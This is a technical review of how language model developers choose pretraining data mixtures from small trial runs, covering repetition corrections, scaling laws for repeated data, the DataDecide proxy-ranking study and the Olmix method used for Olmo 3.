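In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) test a simple correction, which is to shrink every dataset by the same factor as the run. If D is the full token budget, w the domain's share, U the number of tokens in its dataset and S the factor, the repetition count in the trial is

(D/S × w) / (U/S) = D × w / U

S cancels, so the count is the same as in the full run. In the example, the developer would keep only 7.3 million tokens of articles for the trial, and the model would again read them 20.5 times.

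The procedure comes from *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, which used it to choose its own mixture. The company found that low-quality text became much less useful after two passes, while high-quality text stayed useful for up to four. It did not measure how much the shrinking itself improved its predictions.

### Trials with WikiText and PubMed

Zhou and colleagues mixed FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, with one of two scarce datasets. WikiText contains 117 million tokens of Wikipedia's highest-rated articles, and the PubMed dataset contains 120 million tokens of abstracts from biomedical papers. The models had 30 million, 124 million, 345 million, 757 million and 1.17 billion parameters. The full run was about 3.8 billion tokens, and the trial runs were 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 of that length. For each length, the team changed the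 shares in steps of 0.05 until one mixture had a lower held-out loss than those on either side. FineWeb was large enough that no run repeated it.

The table gives the best share of WikiText for the largest model.

| Tokens in the run | Best share, whole dataset | Times the model reads WikiText | Best share, shrunken dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 billion | 100% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 0.47 billion | 70% | 2.8 | 5% |
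| 0.94 billion | 30% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (full run) | 15% | 4.8 | 15% |

The best share of WikiText in the full run was 15%. Without the correction, the shortest trial gave a best share of 100%, so a developer who followed it would train only on WikiText and repeat it 32 times. With the correction, the shortest trial gave 5%. That is much closer but still too low, and in the full run even 10% WikiText gave a loss 0.08 higher than 15% did.

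The next table gives the error of the shortest trial for every model, in percentage points.

| Parameters | WikiText, uncorrected | WikiText, corrected | PubMed, uncorrected | PubMed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 | 55 | 30 | 50 |
| 124 million | 65 | 20 | 65 | 20 |
| 345 million | 75 | 10 | 75 | 10 |
| 757 million | 75 | 5 | 65 | 10 |
| 1.17 billion | 85 | 10 | 70 | 15 |

The correction made the prediction worse for the smallest model. In the full run, that model did best when WikiText made up 75% of the training mixture, with 24 passes over that data. The shortest corrected trial had only 7.3 million tokens of WikiText left, too few for so many passes, and the best WikiText share was 20%.

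The corrected trials put the scarce domain's share too low in all ten cases, and a later study suggests why. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared models trained on repeated web text with models trained on the same number of fresh tokens. The extra loss from repetition depended on the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. A trial that cuts the data to a sixteenth but keeps the model at full size has the same number of passes and a sixteenth of the unique tokens per parameter. Repetition therefore does more harm in the trial than in the full run, so the trial's best mixture contains more web text.

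### Trials at several lengths

The correction is less useful when a developer can run trials of several lengths, because the best number of passes over WikiText changes fairly regularly with run length. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, it rose from 2.0 to 2.8 between the two shortest uncorrected runs, a factor of 1.4 for a doubling in length. Three more doublings at that rate give 7.7 passes, or a 24% share. That is 9 points from the true best share, about the same error as one corrected trial gives. Extrapolating from three lengths gives an error of 5 points with uncorrected trials and 22 with corrected ones. With four lengths, the errors are 1 and 11 points.

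Zhou and colleagues emphasise that one corrected trial takes 6% of the full run's tokens, whereas trials at three and four lengths take 44% and 94%. But for the three largest models, on both datasets, uncorrected trials at two lengths were about as accurate as one corrected trial, and they take 19%. Compared with those, which is the fairer comparison, the corrected trial saves about two thirds of the tokens. These percentages are for a single mixture, so testing ten mixtures at the shortest length takes about 62% of the tokens of one full run.

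The loss curves were also bumpier than the method assumes. In the full run, the largest model had a loss of 3.18 with 30% WikiText, 3.30 with 25% and 3.11 with 15%. A search that stops at the first dip could settle on 30%, the share recorded for the trials of 0.94 and 1.87 billion tokens. Random seeds are unlikely to explain the bump, because repeating ten of the PubMed trials with different seeds changed the loss by at most 0.0085.

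When the mixture included both scarce datasets, one corrected trial was not enough to find the best shares. For the 757-million-parameter model, a single trial put the best share at 7.5% each for WikiText and PubMed, but it was actually 17.5% each. Corrected trials at two lengths found the best mixture exactly. Combining the best shares from the separate experiments, 15% WikiText and 20% PubMed, gave a loss only 0.005 higher, but finding those shares had required full-length runs. The 124-million-parameter model needed corrected trials at all four lengths to come this close.

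### How many repetitions are safe

The usual rule of thumb, that about four repetitions cost little, comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters and repeated the whole corpus, not just one domain. The largest model read 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained on 178 billion different tokens. They estimated how many fresh tokens the repeated corpus is worth:

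effective tokens = U × (1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/k)))

U is the number of unique tokens and r is the number of repetitions. The constant k was about 15, so four passes over the corpus are equivalent to 3.7 passes of fresh text, and sixteen passes to 10.5. The total never exceeds 16, however often the model reads the corpus.

Later studies have qualified the rule. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out that under this formula extra passes can become worthless but never harmful, whereas in real runs the loss eventually rises. They keep the Chinchilla formula, count every repeated token as new, and add a penalty:

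P × (r − 1) × N/U

N is the number of parameters, so the penalty is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. With this one extra constant, the formula fitted the 2023 runs better than the original did. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the best choice under the older law was 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave a perplexity of 19.3. Under a version of the new law with four constants, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave a better perplexity of 17.7. The harm from repetition also depends on the training settings. Strong weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, reduced P by about 70%.

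The safe number of passes also depends on D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong calculated that repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones at about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, which gives 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. This dependence may explain why Zhou and colleagues' 30-million-parameter model did best with 24 passes over WikiText and their 1.17-billion-parameter model with about 5. They attribute the difference to model size, but they trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the smallest had 125 tokens per parameter and the largest only 3.2.

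Repetition also raises the loss more in some domains than in others. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) held a domain's share of the mixture constant and replaced unique tokens with repeats. Four passes over mathematics text raised the loss only slightly, but the loss on Wikipedia text was clearly worse after two.

### Apple's formula for the best share

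A mixture can tolerate more repetition than a corpus that repeats in full, because the web text keeps supplying new tokens. In the Apple runs by Sedova and colleagues, the best repetition count for the scarce domain reached 15 to 20. The scarce domains included French, Swahili and mathematics as well as German. Their law starts from the 2023 formula but applies it only to the scarce domain:

D_eff = (1 − w) × D + τ × U × (1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/k)))

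L = E + B/D_eff^b + γw

L is the loss on the scarce domain, D is the token budget, and w is the scarce domain's share. The constant τ is the value of a fresh token from the scarce domain relative to a token of web text, and γw adjusts for the share itself. Another version adds terms for model size.

To find the best share, the developer fits the constants to small runs and tries every value of w in the formula. Without the term γw, the answer can be worked out by hand. Moving one more token from web text to the scarce domain loses one effective token and gains τ × e^(−(r−1)/k). The two are equal when

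r = 1 + k × ln τ

If k is 5 and τ is 30, the best repetition count is 18, whatever the token budget. With 100 million tokens of scarce text, the best share is 18% of a 10-billion-token run and 4.5% of a 40-billion-token run. Adding the term γw makes the best count vary with the budget, and in the experiments the best count rose as runs got longer.

The measured shares follow this pattern. With 50 million tokens of German, the best share was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares amount to roughly 20 passes over the German text. Using the small model's share for the larger model would have meant about 100 passes.

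When Sedova and colleagues fitted the law to the first half of each run, the share of German it predicted to be best for the second half was typically within a factor of 1.2 of the true one. Predicting the best share for a larger model was harder. When they left the largest model out of the fit, following the law's prediction for that model wasted 58% of the tokens for German and 24% for mathematics. The exact repetition count often matters little. In runs with two scarce domains, a wide range of counts did as well as the best count did with 10% less computation. Those runs also showed that a developer can choose the count for each domain separately. Training on Wikipedia 35 times and scientific papers 17 times, the counts the law predicted for each domain on its own, beat the best mixture that gave the two domains shares in proportion to their size.

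Repeating data 15 to 20 times may be too much for ordinary training. Apple's runs used a constant learning rate, and Li and colleagues found that models tolerate fewer repetitions the earlier the rate starts to fall. Even with a constant rate, their best counts were only 3 to 6, though their scarce datasets made up 2.5% to 10% of the token budget, compared with 0.5% or less for the 50 million tokens of German. A cruder safeguard is to cap repetition when choosing the mixture, as in *Olmix*.

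When a quality filter makes the data scarce, training on lower-ranked data is also an alternative to repetition. Sedova and colleagues compared repeating the top 1% of web pages with using the next 9%, a much larger set. After 30 billion tokens, the best loss on high-quality text was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the next 9%.

### Loss on other text, and other model sizes

Zhou and colleagues measured loss only on WikiText and PubMed. On such a test, web pages help mainly by preventing overfitting, so it is not surprising that a trial with almost no repetition favoured 100% WikiText. A developer who also tested the model on general text would probably have seen a smaller error from the uncorrected trial. The choice of test also mattered in the Apple experiments. As the German dataset grew from 50 million to 1 billion tokens, the 101-million-parameter model needed a larger share of German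 training data to do best on German text. Its average score on German benchmarks rose from 37.2% to 38.6%, but its score on the English versions fell from 43.7% to 39.7%.

It is less clear whether repetition itself harms performance on other text. Li and colleagues kept the shares of mathematics and web text constant and found that training on the mathematics one, two or four times made little difference to the loss on arXiv papers and news. But *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that a 344-million-parameter model that spent 10% of its training computation on repeated documents did no better than one trained without repetition using 67% as much computation. That figure is for the most harmful number of repetitions, and Li and colleagues may have tested too few passes to see the effect.

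The WikiText and PubMed trials also used the same model size as the full run, so they don't show whether a small proxy model can find the right repetition count for a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, tested this with 100 million tokens of PubMed text, which made up a fixed 80% of the mixture. At 520 million parameters, the best of the seven counts they tried was 8. Using the count that was best at 80 million parameters instead raised the loss by 0.85. They had more success when they extended the loss curves of three small models to the larger size and kept the three most promising counts. For both PubMed and a collection of court decisions, those three included the best count.

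Li and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the best repetition count rising slightly as models grew. The results differ because Wang and Kanamori kept their dataset the same size, while Li and colleagues increased the dataset and the token budget in proportion to the model. Chai and Xiong saw both patterns. With a fixed corpus, the best count fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion, but it barely changed when the corpus grew with the model. A trial that shrinks the model, the datasets and the token budget by the same factor should therefore give a usable repetition count. Li and colleagues' runs support this for mixtures with one scarce domain, but they did not test mixtures that repeat several domains at once.

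## DataDecide: how often small models pick the right corpus

Researchers who choose a mixture from small runs usually report how closely their formula predicts a loss, but a developer needs to know which corpus will produce the better large model. Even small prediction errors can reverse the order of two good corpora. Suppose large models trained on three corpora reach accuracies of 50%, 49% and 45%. The table compares two ways of choosing a corpus before training the large models.

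| | Corpus A | Corpus B | Corpus C | Average error | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's accuracy | 50.0 | 49.0 | 45.0 | – | – |
| Scaling law's prediction | 49.2 | 49.6 | 45.3 | 0.6 | 2 of 3 |
| Small model's accuracy | 41.0 | 40.0 | 37.0 | 8.7 | 3 of 3 |

The scaling law's predictions are off by less than a point on each corpus, but they wrongly rank B ahead of A. The small models' scores are far too low by similar amounts on both corpora, so they correctly rank A first.

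Decision accuracy is the share of corpus pairs for which a method correctly predicts which corpus will produce the better model at large scale. It is 67% for the scaling law and 100% for the small models, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. A decision accuracy of 80% is equivalent to a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.6.

### The 25 corpora

To measure decision accuracy, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models for DataDecide, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the data. The smallest models were trained on 0.4 billion tokens and the largest on 100 billion. Each model's score is its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the two ARC sets. The better corpus in a pair is the one with the higher average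 score over the three runs at 1 billion parameters.

Eight of the 25 corpora are directly relevant to the mixture of domains. All eight are based on Dolma 1.7, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens. Their descriptions come from the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

| Corpus | Composition |
|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | Web pages, code, papers, Reddit posts and other sources |
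| No code | Without StarCoder (program code) and Stack Exchange |
| No mathematics or code | Also without arXiv papers and two collections of mathematical text |
| No Reddit | Without Reddit posts |
| No Flan | Without Flan, a collection of instructions with answers |
| Three blends | 25%, 50% or 75% DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, and the rest Dolma 1.7 |

The "no code" corpus also lacks a large question-and-answer forum, so comparing it with the full corpus can't separate the effect of code from that of forum text. The design is otherwise cleaner than the Pile experiment by Longpre and colleagues, in which removing a domain also shrank the corpus. Here the token budget stays the same, and Dolma is large enough to replace the removed text without repeating any.

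The DataDecide paper studies how accurate the predictions are, so it does not report how each removal or blend changed the scores. The team released the models and their results, which Hamidieh and colleagues used to compare corpora with and without code.

Most of the other corpora are filtered versions of web text. Of the 300 possible pairs, only 10 compare two versions of Dolma 1.7 that differ just in their domains. A method could get all 10 wrong and lose only 3.3 percentage points of decision accuracy. DataDecide therefore mainly tests choices between web filters. *Olmix* tests domain mixtures more directly.

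### Ranking by a single small size

The simplest method is to train one small model on each corpus and choose the corpus with the best score. With 150-million-parameter models, this picks the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, and each run takes about 2% of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter run. Partly training a larger model predicts the better corpus about as well as fully training a smaller one with the same computation.

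Magnusson and colleagues compared this with eight methods based on scaling laws. The standard version has two steps, and the developer fits both separately for each corpus:

L = A/C^α + E

accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L_0)))

L is the loss on a benchmark's correct answers and C is the computation used for training. The other symbols are constants. The first formula predicts the large model's loss, and the second converts it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve like the one in CAMEL.

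None of the eight methods had a higher decision accuracy than single-size ranking for the same computation. The five best predicted the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models with average errors of 2.6 to 3.2 percentage points, and the other three had errors of 17 to 65 points. Fitting also takes more computation because it needs at least three model sizes. Runs at 150, 300 and 530 million parameters take about 34% of the target's computation, compared with 24% for the 530-million-parameter run alone.

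If corpus A is better for small models and corpus B for large ones, ranking them by small-model results always picks the wrong corpus for large models, while a scaling law could in principle predict the crossover. Magnusson and colleagues saw many curves cross but found it hard to distinguish real crossovers from noise. Simple ranking is highly accurate, which suggests that the better corpus changes with model size in relatively few pairs. This fits RegMix's assumption of a stable ranking, at least up to 1 billion parameters.

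An 80% decision accuracy is less reassuring than it sounds, because it counts every pair of corpora equally and a developer trains on only one corpus. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) reanalysed the released scores and found that, at 1 billion parameters, the best corpus scored 7.6 points above the worst. A method that ranked the worst corpus first and ordered the others perfectly would get only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong, a decision accuracy of 92%. But a developer who followed it would get a model that scored 7.6 points below the best. None of the 13 smaller sizes had a decision accuracy above 89%. The corpus ranked first using the small models came within one point of the best for only 4 of the 13 sizes.

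High learning rates may explain some of the small models' errors. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tested three kinds of proxy model with 70 to 125 million parameters. With standard learning rates, their ranking of data choices had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from large models. With much smaller learning rates, the correlation was above 0.92 for all three. DataDecide's smallest models had the highest learning rates, 0.014 at 4 million parameters compared with 0.0021 at 1 billion. Repeating some of the small runs with lower rates would show whether DataDecide's figure of 80% can be improved with little extra compute.

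### Easy and hard benchmarks

The computation needed for a good decision depends heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy is predictable with about 100,000 times less computation than the target run, and MMLU and ARC Challenge also take little computation to predict. Small models are almost no help in predicting HellaSwag until the runs reach a certain size, after which decision accuracy rises steadily. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, decision accuracy rises above guessing only with partly trained models of the target size.

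Small models pick the right corpus more often if the developer compares the probability they give to the correct answer instead of their accuracy. Like bits per byte, this probability registers improvements that accuracy misses. The advantage is clearest on programming tests, because if every small model solves no problems, all 25 corpora tie at zero, but the probabilities of the correct programs still differ. With this measure, decision accuracy on HumanEval and MBPP rises from near guessing to about 80%, even though the target is still the large model's share of solved problems. On MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the two programming tests, Magnusson and colleagues picked the better corpus in more than 80% of pairs with 0.01% of the large model's computation, about as much as a 10-million-parameter run uses.

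How predictable a benchmark is depends on how far apart the corpora score and how much scores vary between runs on the same corpus. Using probabilities often widens the gap or reduces the variation. *Signal and Noise* divided the largest gap between corpora by the variation over a model's last few checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while neither the gap nor the variation was a good predictor alone.

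The table gives the decision accuracy from 150 million to 1 billion parameters in *Signal and Noise*, using the DataDecide models.

| Benchmark | Ranked by accuracy | Ranked by bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Social IQA | 55.0% | 80.0% |
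| GSM8K | 46.0% | 76.7% |

The second column probably overstates how reliably small models pick the right corpus. The paper's definition uses the same measure to rank the small and large models, so the small models have to predict the large models' bits per byte, not their accuracy. This difference matters most for mathematics. In DataDecide, the probability that small models gave the correct answer was almost useless for predicting which large models would solve more mathematics problems. Decision accuracy passed 80% only when the large models were also ranked by probability.

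The probability measure also has a weakness at larger sizes, since plain accuracy tends to predict better once the small model is trained with more than about a tenth of the target's computation. Magnusson and colleagues found that the total probability of all the options, right and wrong, predicted about as well as the probability of the correct one. They suggest that the probability measure reflects how much text similar to the benchmark a model was trained on. This is useful for comparing corpora with small models, but it doesn't measure the ability to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

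Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, replace the benchmark answers with worked solutions written by a much stronger model. They check how often the next token in a solution is among a small model's five most likely guesses, with more weight on common tokens. This ranks more than 85% of DataDecide's pairs correctly with about 0.001% of the target's computation. Ranking by benchmark accuracy needs more than 10% to do as well. However, they chose this measure after comparing 80 on the same 25 corpora, so it may do less well on new corpora.

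### Variation between seeds

At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed is as high as 2 points on most benchmarks for some corpora. Suppose that one corpus is truly better than another by 1 point, and that the standard deviation is 2 points for both. If run-to-run differences follow a bell curve, the chance that the better corpus also scores higher is:

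| Runs per corpus | True gap of 1 point | True gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 96% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 22 | 95% | Almost certain |

This limits every prediction method, because the target ranking is noisy. Even a method that always picked the truly better corpus would disagree with DataDecide's three-run averages on 27% of such pairs. An average over ten benchmarks is less noisy than a single benchmark, so noise limits the overall figure less.

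Many mixture studies compare methods with one run per mixture. CAMEL scored 0.6 points higher than Apple's law on a weighted average of seven benchmarks. If each benchmark had a standard deviation of 2 points, with equal weights and independent errors, and the true gap were 0.6 points, the better method would score higher in about 71% of single-run comparisons. That is better than chance but well short of the usual standard of evidence. Noise may also differ between models with 1 billion and 55 billion parameters. By contrast, the 12-point gain on MMLU from Apple's OpenHermes mixture is more than four times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

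Developers can reduce the noise without training more models by averaging each model's last few checkpoints. At 1 billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of training. In *Signal and Noise*, averaging raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 benchmarks when models of 60 million parameters were used to predict the ranking at 1 billion. Averaging doesn't remove the variation between seeds, which requires repeated runs to reduce.

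### From loss to benchmark scores

Mixing laws predict loss, so a developer who cares about benchmarks also has to predict scores from loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed a noisy trend or no trend.

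The choice of held-out text can also change which corpus looks better. The 2024 study included models trained on C4 and on RedPajama. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4 text, models with the same loss had the same HellaSwag scores whichever corpus they had trained on. When they measured it on 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss, probably because RedPajama's code lowers the loss on programming languages without improving HellaSwag scores. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama looked better with one held-out set and C4 with the other.

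They also measured the C4 loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints, covering five corpora and five model sizes. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a smooth trend with loss in these models but an irregular one in the 2024 study. Accuracy on BoolQ showed no trend with loss in the DataDecide models and a clearer one in the 2024 models, which covered a wider range of losses. The two studies used different prompts and model designs, and different numbers of answer options for CommonsenseQA. A conversion from loss to accuracy that was fitted in one setting may therefore fail in another.

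These results don't show that small models choose the wrong corpus, because a score can follow an irregular curve while the corpora stay in the same order, and single-size ranking depends only on that order. The results are a bigger problem for methods such as CAMEL that rely on the conversion.

### Nothing above 1 billion parameters

DataDecide's largest models have about 1 billion parameters, roughly eight times as many as the 150-million-parameter models that pick the better corpus in 80% of pairs. Training Chinchilla took over 800 times as much computation as training one of these largest models. The best corpus at 1 billion parameters may not be the best at Chinchilla's 70 billion, particularly if larger models benefit more from knowledge text, as CAMEL predicts. DataDecide also uses only benchmarks that small models can attempt.

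DataDecide used about 100 tokens per parameter throughout, so it can't separate the effects of model size and token budget on the ranking. The 80% figure may not hold for developers who train with far fewer tokens per parameter. Extending the design would take a lot of computation. The existing runs took about 820,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 processors, and a single 7-billion-parameter run at the same ratio would need about 40 times as much computation as one of the largest existing runs.

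## Olmix: choosing the mixture for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the Olmo 3 language models in late 2025. The models have 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the institute published their training data too. In *Olmix*, the team that chose the mixture describes its method and tests each decision behind methods like RegMix and Data Mixing Laws, such as how large the proxy models should be, how many to train and which formula to fit.

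### Web pages by topic and format

Most of these tests use the 24 web topics from Wettig and colleagues as domains. They defined these topics, and a separate set of formats, by starting with existing web directories, asking a large language model to sort sample pages, and revising the categories it confused. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums. A page's topic reveals little about its format. Automatic clustering of the same pages mostly reproduced the topics and missed the formats.

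They then used RegMix to choose weights for MMLU and HellaSwag together. RegMix gave more weight to science pages and academic writing because of MMLU, and to pages about hobbies and especially tutorials because of HellaSwag. They combined the topic and format divisions by multiplying each topic's share by each format's share, which gives 576 small domains. The table shows the average accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on nine benchmarks.

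| Training corpus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified web pages | 51.6% |
| Reweighted by topic | 53.7% |
| Reweighted by format | 53.4% |
| Reweighted by both | 54.6% |
| Filtered for educational value | 54.2% |
| Filtered and reweighted by both | 56.2% |

The Olmo 3 developers used only topics, so they lost any benefit from also using formats. They also needed a classifier that took less compute to run on trillions of tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that this classifier matched the language models' labels on about 76% of test pages. Of the pages it assigned to software development, 39% had a different label, so the topic domains include some pages from other topics.

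### The procedure

The method in *Olmix* has four steps:

1. Draw random mixtures centred on the natural proportions, which are the shares that the domains have in the available data.
2. Train a proxy model of 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens of each mixture, and measure its bits per byte (BPB) on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering.
3. Fit a formula to each task that predicts BPB from the mixture weights.
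4. Search for the weights with the lowest average predicted BPB, with a cap on repetition and a penalty for moving far from the natural proportions.

The formula is a version of Ye and colleagues' exponential law:

L = c + exp(A_1w_1 + ... + A_mw_m)

L is the BPB on one task, and w_1 to w_m are the weights of the m domains. The team left out Ye and colleagues' multiplier k, which is redundant because the weights add up to one. That leaves m + 1 coefficients per task.

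To test each decision, the team trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of the resulting mixtures and compared their average BPB. Using one formula per task led to a BPB of 0.765, compared with 0.774 for a single formula for the average of all tasks.

### How large and how many

Proxy models of 15 million parameters or more ranked mixtures much as 1-billion-parameter models did, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. Proxies of 1 million parameters reached only 0.73. They represent each token with 16 numbers, which may be too few to learn much about any domain; the 15-million-parameter model uses 128. RegMix reported good results with 1-million-parameter proxies, but Olmix examined its public code and found that the model was closer to 15 million parameters.

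The team tested how many proxy runs a mixture needs by varying the number of runs for 6, 12, 18 and 24 topics. With fewer than 3(m + 1) runs, where m is the number of topics or domains, the chosen mixture was noticeably worse than the best one found for that number of topics. Beyond that point, more runs barely improved it. The rule gives 75 runs for 24 topics and 54 for the 17 domains of RegMix, which used 512. Some earlier researchers had assumed that the number of runs must grow with the square of the number of domains. The team compared each mixture with the best one from the same set of experiments, so the rule shows only when extra runs stop helping this formula. A different formula might still find a better mixture.

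The choice of random mixtures also mattered. For web topics, including many mixtures that left out some topics worked better. For seven sources, such as web pages, code and arXiv papers, results were better when every mixture contained all of them. The team suggests this is because some web topics, such as adult content, add little, whereas developers have already picked each source for its value. Centring the random mixtures on a known good mixture instead of the natural proportions made almost no difference (0.763 against 0.765), but centring them on a bad one raised BPB to 0.797.

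### A head-to-head test of the formulas

The team fitted each kind of formula to the same proxy runs, using between 25 and 118 of them, and tested the predictions on new mixtures of the 24 topics. Which formula predicted best depended on the number of runs:

| Formula | Mixtures in its original study | Result on the same proxy runs |
|---|---|---|
| BiMix | 4 | Best with 25 runs |
| Exponential law | 20 | Best with 75 runs or more |
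| LightGBM, as in RegMix | 512 | Still needed more than 118 runs |

This explains much of the earlier disagreement, because each group tested its own formula with a run count that suited it and reported a good fit.

The team then used 128 runs to choose a mixture with each formula and trained 1-billion-parameter models on those mixtures. The exponential law's mixture had the lowest BPB at 0.765, followed by BiMix's at 0.768 and AutoScale's at 0.798. The 0.003 gap between the first two is tiny, and the team treated a difference of 0.002 between two other mixtures as a tie. The exponential law also came first on the seven sources.

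The test is weaker evidence about the original BiMix and AutoScale, because the team had to adapt both methods to predict benchmark tasks. BiMix also can't handle shares of zero, which were common in the topic mixtures, because it is a power law. LightGBM might overtake the exponential law with 512 runs, but nobody has tested this on the same data. The team also noticed that RegMix had used the same mixtures to decide when to stop fitting and to report its accuracy, so its correlation of 0.97 is probably a bit too high.

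### Capping repetition

None of the earlier methods in the comparison limits how often a model reads a scarce domain. Suppose that code makes up 5% of the available data and the token budget equals all the available data. A mixture with 40% code would then read the code eight times. The team prevents this with a cap on each weight:

w_j ≤ k × N_j / R

N_j is the number of tokens available in domain j, R is the token budget of the final run, and k is the maximum repetition count. With k = 4, the code share in the example can't exceed 20%.

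The cap can apply to the proxy runs, to the final search or to both. The team compared the three options for a budget of 6 trillion tokens and a limit of four passes:

| Where the cap applies | Most passes over any domain | BPB at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy runs only | 5 | 0.775 |
| Search only | 4 | 0.765 |
| Both | 4 | 0.786 |

Capping only the search did best, probably because the proxies then cover a wider range of mixtures and the formula learns more from them.

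The cap strongly affects the mixture. As the team raised the cap k from 2 to no limit, the share of software development pages kept growing and the share of literature shrank. In a later experiment with a budget of 1 trillion tokens, the method allocated 13.6% to mathematical web pages and 7.2% to Python code. Both shares are the maximum that four passes over the data allow, so a looser cap would probably have raised them further.

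The 1-billion-parameter models trained on only 100 billion tokens, so a mixture capped for a 1-trillion-token run used at most 40% of any domain. These experiments therefore don't show that four passes are harmless. The limit is based on separate studies of repetition.

### Why the exact optimum did worse

With the exponential law, a computer can find the weights with the lowest predicted BPB exactly. The team compared this optimum with the result of adding a penalty to the prediction:

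0.05 × (w_1 ln(w_1/n_1) + ... + w_m ln(w_m/n_m))

Here n_j is the natural proportion of domain j. The penalty is zero at the natural proportions and grows faster the further a mixture moves from them. If the available data is 90% web text and 10% code, raising code to 20% adds a penalty of 0.002 BPB, and raising it to 50% adds 0.026 BPB. Moving to 50% is worthwhile only if the formula predicts a gain larger than 0.026 BPB.

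As expected, the exact optimum had the lowest predicted BPB. But when the team trained 1-billion-parameter models, the penalised mixture did better, for both topics and sources. The formula makes errors, and a search for the lowest prediction tends to pick mixtures whose BPB it underestimates. These mixtures are often extreme, and few proxy runs used similar ones because the team drew most mixtures near the natural proportions. The penalty keeps the search closer to mixtures that the proxies tested. It also guards against differences between the 30-million-parameter proxies and the larger model.

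### Reusing a mixture when the domains change

Developers add, remove, split and clean datasets throughout a project, and every change can make the old mixture out of date. Instead of starting again, the team freezes the proportions among the unchanged domains and treats them as a single domain. For example, if a fourth domain is added to three weighted 25%, 25% and 50%, the proxy runs only need to compare the old mixture with the new domain. If the best weights are 40% for the old mixture and 60% for the new domain, the full mixture is 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

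If the developer removes the first domain instead, the other two keep their ratio and become 33% and 67% of the mixture, which requires no new runs. If the developer splits the first domain in two, the runs compare the two new parts and the frozen pair, which is treated as a single unit.

Reuse works badly if the new data changes which of the old domains are useful. When the team added program code to the web topics, the best share of software development pages changed sharply, because both domains affect the same programming tasks. Recomputing that topic's share along with the code's improved the result. The team had to use judgement to spot such overlaps, since it has no general rule for finding them.

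To test the idea, the team started with the 24 web topics and made five changes like those in a real project, ending with 64 domains. The table gives the number of proxy runs at each stage.

| Stage | Starting again | Reusing the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 24 web topics | 64 | 64 |
| Add 15 programming languages | 128 | 64 |
| Add six sources, such as arXiv and Wikipedia | 128 | 16 |
| Clean the scientific PDFs | 128 | 8 |
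| Remove one mathematics source | 128 | 0 |
| Split the PDFs by topic | 256 | 64 |
| Total | 832 | 216 |

A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture from reuse had an average BPB 11.6% better than one trained on the natural proportions. Starting again at every stage improved BPB by 12.2%, so reuse achieved 95% of the gain with 74% fewer runs. Reuse that also recomputed a few related domains improved BPB by 12.0% with 272 runs, and the resulting mixture matched the final result of the natural proportions in about a third of the training steps.

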